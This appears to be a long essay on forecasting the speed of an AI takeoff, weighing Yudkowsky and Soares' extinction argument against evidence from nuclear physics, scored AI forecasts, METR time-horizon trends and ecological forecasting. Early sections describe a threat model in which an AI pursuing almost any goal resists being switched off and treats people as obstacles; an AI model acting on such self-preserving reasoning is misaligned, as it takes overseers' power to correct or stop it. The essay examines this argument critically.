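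No AI has a record of this kind outside games. In the rest of the world, the rules can be unclear and the players start with very unequal resources. Even in chess, a player with only a king left can't checkmate anyone, however skilled they are. So anyone who argues that a superintelligence would defeat humanity as surely as Stockfish defeats a beginner has to show that intelligence matters as much in the world as it does in chess. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compare our position to that of the Aztecs facing guns. This may be a good comparison, but people who rule out historical analogies can't use it.

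### Predicting the outcome without knowing the goal

Yudkowsky and Soares divide forecasts into easy and hard calls. "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints," they write in a passage that appears in *Book Review*, a long summary of their book. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after someone drops it into hot water, but everyone knows the ice will melt. They don't know which lottery numbers you will choose or which will come up, but they know you won't win. They think it is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive or what weapons it might use, but easy to predict that everyone will die if anyone builds it with anything like current methods.

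A page on the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, again uses chess to argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will get what it wants.

Predicting where an AI will steer events without knowing its path requires knowing what it wants. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in his example of a friend driving him to the airport, where he had to know that the friend wanted him to catch the flight, was good at planning and knew the city. Yet he and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict". If so, we can't use this method to predict the outcome with confidence.

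Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very different goals call for many of the same actions, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. Wherever a driver is going, she needs fuel and doesn't want to crash. In an example from Arbital, if a giant alien machine contained superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Likewise, an AI with almost any goal could use more energy and computing power, and would do worse if people switched it off. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people would be in its way.

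This is a reason to expect certain kinds of behaviour, but it doesn't make human extinction as predictable as melting ice. An AI that cared about people might want more electricity but be unwilling to take it from a hospital. The argument therefore needs the further premise that AI is very unlikely to care about people in the right way.

We know an ice cube will melt because almost all the arrangements its molecules could reach are liquid, and physicists have tested their way of counting those arrangements. A similar forecast about AI needs more than the claim that most possible goals are bad for people, because developers don't pick a goal at random. To turn "most goals" into a probability, a forecaster has to know how training favours some goals over others. Otherwise they are using the principle of indifference, which treats every goal as equally likely, and the answer depends on how they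 list the goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce preferences as strange as those natural selection produced in humans. Natural selection favored ancestors who found calories, and their descendants ended up liking ice cream, which nobody could have predicted from the ancestral diet. This is evidence that training can produce unintended preferences, but it comes from a single process very different from modern AI training, so it can't show how often this happens or how far those preferences would be from the intended ones.

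It is also uncertain how consistently an AI would pursue its goals. *Book Review* points out that people mostly follow habits rather than steer towards a chosen outcome, because their time and attention are limited. The reviewer expects a sufficiently advanced mind without those limits to steer all the time. That is plausible for a mind with no limits, but an AI at the end of T would still have some, and we can't tell how many from the description "far more capable than any person".

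In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would certainly choose to, and he thinks the comparison with physics implies too much confidence. He would still rather nobody built one, whether the chance of disaster is 10% or 90%. It is easier to forecast what a very capable AI could do than what it would do, and the easier forecast is enough for Quirk to prefer that nobody build one.

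### Nuclear energy before anyone could release it

A good example of a predictable end with an unpredictable path comes from physics. In 1903, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy estimated that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times, and perhaps a million times, as much energy as any chemical change in the same amount of matter, but they had no way to speed up radioactive change.

By 1920, Francis Aston had measured atomic masses well enough for a better calculation. In modern figures, a hydrogen atom has a mass of 1.0078 units and a helium atom 4.0026. Four hydrogen atoms have a total mass of 4.0313 units, so if they combined into one helium atom, about 0.7% of their mass would become energy, according to Einstein's equation E = mc². A gram of hydrogen would release about 640 billion joules, as much as burning roughly 20 tonnes of coal.

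Physicists could calculate the total energy released when atoms combine without knowing how to make them combine. They needed only the masses before and after, because energy is conserved and the total is therefore the same however the atoms combine.

The same method works for uranium. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium atoms had split. Meitner used known atomic masses to calculate that the pieces would together be lighter than the original atom by about a fifth of the mass of a proton. That is 0.09% of a uranium atom's mass, but splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium would release as much energy as about 20,000 tonnes of TNT. That energy caused the jump of about 7,000 years that AI Impacts found in the trend for explosives.

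H. G. Wells was not a physicist, but after reading Soddy's book on radium he put "atomic bombs" in a novel published in 1914. He predicted the weapon but was wrong about how it would work. He imagined a faster kind of radioactive decay, so his bombs went on exploding for weeks.

Physicists were much worse at predicting dates. In September 1933, Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had helped measure how much energy atoms contained, but the only way he knew to release it was to fire particles at them, and so few particles hit that the process used more energy than it released. The next morning, Leo Szilard thought of another method, a chain reaction like the one Fermi later produced in Chicago.

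Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction, and it took another five years for anyone to recognise that uranium could split. Fermi's team had already split some in 1934 without realising it, so the discovery could easily have come four years earlier. In 1939, Fermi still thought there was only about a 10% chance of a chain reaction in uranium. His pile sustained one in 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

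Toby Ord and Yudkowsky have both used Rutherford's remark to show how badly experts can misjudge a technology. In *Failures in technology forecasting*, Michael Aird replies that the timing was less of a coincidence than it sounds because, as Ord mentions in a footnote, Rutherford's confidence annoyed Szilard and inspired him to look for a way to do what Rutherford had dismissed. One reader answered in the comments that this makes the episode even better evidence of unpredictability, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to prompt the discovery. Aird is right that the remark is weaker evidence of how close the discovery already was, but the reader is right that its date was hard to predict, since a forecaster would have had to foresee how one irritated physicist would react to a newspaper report.

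Knowing how much energy there was could also mislead people. *Don't Worry*, an essay on fears that nuclear experiments might destroy the Earth, traces the idea of a chain reaction blowing up the world to the first years of the twentieth century. The energy was there, but a 1946 Los Alamos report concluded that a nuclear explosion was unlikely to set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. The mass calculation gives the most energy a reaction could release, but doesn't show that anything will release it.

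### A spaceship nobody built

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is relatively easy to predict that if something looks physically possible, someone will eventually do it. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who had worked on the atomic bomb, thought of a spaceship that would drop nuclear bombs behind itself and be pushed forward by the explosions. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he later called this his greatest work.

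American engineers began developing a spaceship propelled by nuclear explosions in 1958, under the name Project Orion. The next year, a one-metre model using chemical explosives rose 56 metres. But in 1963 the United States signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, and the project ended in 1965. Nobody has flown such a ship in the eighty years since the first atomic bomb.

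Orion shows that the rule is of little use to anyone planning for the next few decades, though it doesn't refute the rule, because "eventually" has no deadline. It also shows that rivalry alone may not be enough, since the United States and the Soviet Union were competing fiercely in space at the time. Chemical rockets could reach the moon without spreading fallout, so neither country needed Orion badly enough to build it.

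### Which features can be bounded

Some physical limits are more reliable than others. In 1862, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the sun had probably been shining for less than 100 million years, because gravity could not have supplied its heat for longer. The sun is about 4.6 billion years old. Kelvin was wrong because his limit covered only the energy sources he knew about, and nobody had yet discovered nuclear energy. He did add that there might be sources "now unknown to us". Conservation of energy is a safer basis for a forecast because it applies to every source, including those nobody has thought of.

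*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests that physicists understand energy production so well that humans would have at least considered whatever a superintelligence built. Kelvin relied on the same kind of limit and was wrong. A safer claim, made by one contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, is that superhuman minds still won't travel faster than light.

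Physics can also show how much room there is for improvement. For example, Yudkowsky's minds running a million times faster than ours seem physically possible because the fastest human neurons fire only about 1,000 times a second and their signals travel at no more than 150 metres a second, about one two-millionth of the speed of light. Like Aston's masses for hydrogen, these figures suggest what is possible but not how to achieve it or how long that would take. The end point of T therefore looks physically possible, but the figures are compatible with a T of six months or fifty years.

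Incentives can narrow the possibilities further. A forecaster should ask who would benefit from a technology, whether a cheaper alternative would do, and whether the early versions would be worth having. AI does much better on these questions than Orion did, since a company can sell each improvement without waiting for superintelligence. We can therefore reasonably expect strong pressure to keep improving AI. But incentives don't determine how people will weigh that pressure against the dangers, as the test ban showed.

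Predicting who will gain is much harder. A uranium atom held the same energy in Berlin as in Chicago, so no one could have used Aston's tables to predict which country would build a bomb first. That depended partly on which countries had driven out their physicists. Szilard left Germany in 1933 and Fermi left Italy in 1938, and both ended up working for the United States. Similarly, an estimate of what AI could eventually do doesn't show which company or country will control it, or whether anyone will.

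People's responses are even harder to predict, partly because people may respond to the forecast itself. Quirk observes that those who expected nuclear war to destroy everything within a few decades were right about the danger but wrong about "humanity's ability to decide not to die". A physicist in 1920 could have calculated the energy of a bomb, but not whether governments with thousands of bombs would use them.

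## Checking forecasts against what happened

Nobody can score a forecast of T yet, because T has not begun. But the dates of some older predictions about AI have passed, so we can ask whether people did better by extending past trends, by reasoning from causes, or by doing neither. Most of these predictions were about arrival, meaning when AI would reach a certain level, and a few were about the direction AI development would take. Almost none were about how fast progress would be once AI did the research.

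### The 2022 tournament

In the summer and autumn of 2022, 169 people competed to answer questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, so the results don't isolate the effect of any one method.

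By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on four results in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
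| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Progress in language models contributed to all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000. Forecasters therefore don't always underestimate new technology, even though they underestimated progress in AI.

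The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but no better than extending the trend.

This is the most direct comparison we have between trends and human judgement, and the trends did at least as well. But many of the questions suited both formulas, because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Someone who assumed no change in AI's test scores would have done even worse than the superforecasters.

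Knowing a field may help forecasters more when the field is changing quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a smaller contest on AI test scores, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. The best-calibrated forecasts, meaning those whose probabilities best matched what happened, came from the Metaculus crowd and from Steinhardt, who drew on knowledge of machine learning. AI researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

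Neither contest tells us whom to trust about T. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. (Even if it had, Narayanan and Kapoor would object that a good overall score is little evidence of skill at judging rare events.)

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about the Olympiad in November 2021. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano looked up old problems and medal thresholds and settled on 8% (Christiano 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

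In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Both models failed on the sixth problem, the hardest by Christiano's definition, so the outcome he had given a 4% chance did not happen.

Yudkowsky had thought an AI gold medal twice as likely as Christiano had. If you trusted them equally beforehand and had no other evidence, you should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about 10% relative to Yudkowsky, because he had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. But Christiano thought it would be reasonable to update much less, since neither had considered the question very carefully.

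More usefully for T, Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends heavily on where people direct their engineering effort, rather than on slow, smooth growth in model size. That update means treating a gold medal as about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff is going to be hard as if it isn't.

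AI's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) may be weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. With a slightly harder set, the same models might have missed gold. The forecasts of 8% and 16% therefore both depended partly on which problems the contest would choose.

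The bet also doesn't show whether trends or causes are a better guide. Christiano described his number as an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said there was almost no trend to extend. He and Yudkowsky had looked for questions that bore more directly on their disagreement about takeoff, but couldn't agree on one. For example, Yudkowsky doubted that the world economy would double in any four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until just before then.

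Forecasts of an unprecedented technology will often be hard to test early. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff and someone who expects a gradual one may agree about most of what happens before the takeoff begins, so there are few chances to find out who is right.

### What held up from the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky makes a better comparison, because Hanson relied on tested economic ideas and Yudkowsky on causal reasoning. In 2023 a reader went through about 700 pages of their arguments, written between 2008 and 2013, looking for predictions that could be checked against later events. For each prediction, the reader asked whether someone who believed Hanson or Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened.

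| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, lead to capable AI? | It was promising | It had almost no chance | Systems that learn from data far surpassed it |
| Would AI programs or computer copies of human brains come first? | Brain copies, by a small margin | AI programs | AI is far ahead |
| Would AI designs become similar enough for improvements to spread easily? | Yes | Probably not before a takeoff | Most leading systems use transformers |
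| Would AI need enormous computing power? | Hardware mattered a lot | Algorithms mattered more, and a 2008 desktop might do | Progress has relied on far more computing |

The reader thought Hanson had done slightly better overall, mainly because of the last two questions, which also matter for takeoff. If improvements spread easily, one AI is less likely to get far ahead of all the others, and if an AI needs a lot of hardware, it can't become superintelligent overnight on a computer in a basement.

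Others disputed the scoring. Companies usually train each new model from scratch instead of transferring what an older one learned, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. The evidence on the value of existing human knowledge was mixed. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but language models learn from a large share of everything people have written.

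Memory also made the debate harder to score. Yudkowsky later said he had argued during the debate that humans can design cars without a part of the brain for car design, as a hint that one system could learn many different skills. The reader searched the debate for this argument and couldn't find it.

I would not conclude from four questions that economics forecasts better than causal reasoning. Economics helped Hanson predict whether designs would converge, which economists had seen happen in other industries, but he was wrong about Cyc, where the question was what a machine needs in order to understand anything. Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly predicted direction, and neither gave probabilities for most of his predictions. The table does not test Hanson's economic doubling times or Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI could transform itself within weeks or hours.

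### The forecast from biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast of AGI, known as *biological anchors*, combined trends with a simple causal model. She made several estimates of how much computing it would take to train an AGI. Some were based on comparisons with the human brain, and one on the computing done by every animal brain in evolutionary history. She then estimated how quickly *effective compute* was growing, meaning the computing available to train an AI, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Her middle estimate put AGI in the early 2050s.

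We can't give Cotra's forecast a final score because AGI has not arrived, but we can check its parts. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But she expected software efficiency to improve by 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. This error and some smaller ones led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew about 10.7-fold.

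If AGI needs a trillion times more effective compute than companies had at the start, they would reach that level in about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, or about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

Cotra had based the software figure mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered this rate because researchers could work directly on recognising images, but not on a transformative AI that didn't exist yet. Later research found that the rate of improvement can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones, where more remains to discover. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

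When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's later version of the model, it predicted AGI in 2030. Alexander treats this as a success for the method. The support is fairly weak, because 2030 is close to what many people now expect but has not been confirmed by events. Still, the result shows that most of the model could be sound even though one poorly researched number moved the answer by more than a decade.

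The forecast was also too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as the date many people now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for treating inputs such as the rate of software progress as single known values. If Cotra had used a wide range for each, the model would have given more probability to early dates.

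Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach. He expected AGI to come sooner because researchers would discover new methods that made the calculation irrelevant. An earlier arrival now looks right, but Alexander thinks no such change of method has occurred, since most progress has come from more computing and steadily better use of it. Some critics answer that the models that appeared around 2024, which improve their answers by reasoning for longer, were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. So people still disagree about whether his reasoning was correct, even on the question of when AGI will arrive, which provides little information about T.

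### *AI 2027* so far

Few forecasts cover an unprecedented technology itself, and *AI 2027* is the best known. It combined a causal story about AI research with the trend in the length of tasks AI can do. It is too early to check its prediction that superintelligence would follow superhuman coding within months. People have scored only its predictions about the lead-up, and they disagree about how accurate those were.

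Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks events are running several months ahead of the scenario. He cites METR, which investigated research at Anthropic and found that AI capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

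Outsiders can't fully check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Part of the case also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

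Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Naam looked at the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google. The lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times the companies' own figures. At OpenAI, the actual length also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied.

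Both could be right, because they measure different things. A company might double its pace by giving AI many short tasks while people still do everything that takes longer. In that case, *AI 2027* would have been roughly right about when AI would start to speed up research, but far too optimistic about how much AI could do alone. The second point matters more for T, because T starts only when AI can do the long tasks too.

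### AI's own record

Forecasters no longer have to start from analogies to telegraphs and steam engines, because AI now has its own record. The best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do each of more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software, usually by timing them. It then calculates the length of task at which a particular AI would succeed half the time. The time horizon measures how hard a task the AI can manage, not how long the AI runs. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

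In January 2026 Cotra used this measure to forecast the rest of the year. The best model METR had measured had a time horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up, and gave 15 to 40 hours as her likely range. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had already measured a model at about 12 hours by early March. She thought her forecast was much too low, though that measurement's uncertainty range was 5.3 to 66 hours.

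The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over three years, doubling every 165 days would multiply the time horizon by about 100, and doubling every 131 days by about 330. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 barely changed from 196 days, so a forecaster also has to choose how far back to start.

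By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, because it had too few tasks that long. In November it added much longer and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at work that requires judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

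*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports a similar weakness. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, though two reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. These tasks are harder than software problems with automatic marking, and closer to the work AI must do before T begins.

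Anthropic's figures suggest much faster change. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

How soon the share approaches 100% depends on the curve used to extend the trend. Suppose the February figure was exactly 1%. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 51% in February 2027 and about 100% a year later. But many new technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The simplest such curve through the same two points gives 92% in February 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

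Two points aren't enough to determine which curve is right. The last few per cent may also be the hardest, if they consist of the kind of judgement that METR and Epoch AI found lacking. These are all forecasts of when T will start, not of how long it will last.

### How errors grow, and when a trend breaks

The further ahead someone extends a trend, the larger the error they should expect. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how much larger in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using cost records for 53 technologies. They made forecasts from earlier points in each record, using only the data available by then, and compared them with the actual costs.

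In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by the same average amount each year, plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks add up, contributing τσ² to the variance of the forecast error after τ years. The forecaster must also estimate the average change from only m years of data. That estimate has a variance of σ²/m, and because the forecaster applies it τ times, it contributes τ²σ²/m. The total variance is σ²(τ + τ²/m).

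If a typical shock is about 10% a year, the typical error grows like this:

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 years of data | Typical error with 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 times | 1.11 times |
| 5 | 1.37 times | 1.28 times |
| 10 | 1.73 times | 1.47 times |
| 20 | 2.72 times | 1.88 times |

More data barely improve a forecast for next year but make a large difference to one twenty years out. The fast part of the time-horizon trend covers only about three years, so a forecaster should trust it much more for the next year than for 2035.

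The formula also assumes that the causes of the old trend will continue. By the Lucas critique, this may stop being true once AI takes over the research. Suppose someone in October 2025 had extended Anthropic's earlier rate of progress for a year. If METR's central estimate is right and the faster pace held throughout, the company made about two years' progress at the earlier rate, and the forecast was too low by about a year's progress.

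A trend in AI could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the recent fast growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been quickly increasing the share of their computing spent on reinforcement learning, and this source of growth would run out once the share was large. A shortage of computing for experiments could also slow progress, as it does in the models of takeoff.

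Someone who extends the trend therefore needs a causal argument for when to stop trusting it. Without one, the forecast errors Farmer and Lafond reported are best treated as the minimum to expect.

### Forecasting in climates nobody has seen

Ecologists have a similar problem with climate change, and they have found a way to test how much novelty harms a forecast. They predict where each plant species will grow from the climates where it grows now, but some future climates will have no match anywhere on Earth today. John Williams and Stephen Jackson described this danger in *Novel climates, no-analog communities, and ecological surprises* (2007). Toward the end of the last ice age, parts of North America had climates unlike any today, and spruce grew there alongside ash and other broad-leaved trees in combinations that no longer exist.

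Ecologists measure how unprecedented a future climate is by comparing it with today's climate in every place on Earth. For each place, they take the difference in each of several variables, such as summer temperature and winter rainfall, and divide it by how much that variable normally changes from year to year. If temperature differs by three of these units and rainfall by four, the overall distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The smallest distance is how far the future climate is from any that people can now observe.

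Matthew Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested how this distance affects forecasts in *How will climate novelty influence ecological forecasts?* (2018). They used fossil pollen, a record of the plants that grew in eastern North America over the past 21,000 years, to check how well models predicted plant life in periods with less familiar climates. Accuracy fell as the climates became more novel. If emissions stay high, the researchers expect novelty late this century to match or exceed its peak in those 21,000 years, and forecasts to get steadily worse as it rises. Models that also account for which species tend to grow together may hold up somewhat better.

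The ecologists' forecasts lost accuracy gradually, and the ecologists could estimate how much. This is evidence against assuming that past experience is useless for forecasting something unprecedented. It also suggests that forecasters should widen their range for T as AI research becomes less like the research in the data, rather than keep the old range or discard the data.

The rate at which ecological forecasts get worse does not apply to AI forecasts. Ecologists know that temperature and rainfall matter to plants, but there is no agreement on what determines the speed of AI research. Ecologists also had pollen records of climate changes over thousands of years, while there is no record of an earlier AI takeoff. Unlike a spruce in a warming climate, an AI that does research may also redesign itself and so change the process that forecasters are trying to predict.

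Forecasters could still copy the method by fitting a model of AI progress to the years when people did almost all the research, then checking its errors as AI's share of the research rises from 1% to 26% and beyond. If the errors stay small, forecasters would have some reason to trust the model a little further into T. If the errors grow quickly, forecasters would learn this before T starts, as long as companies publish the figures.
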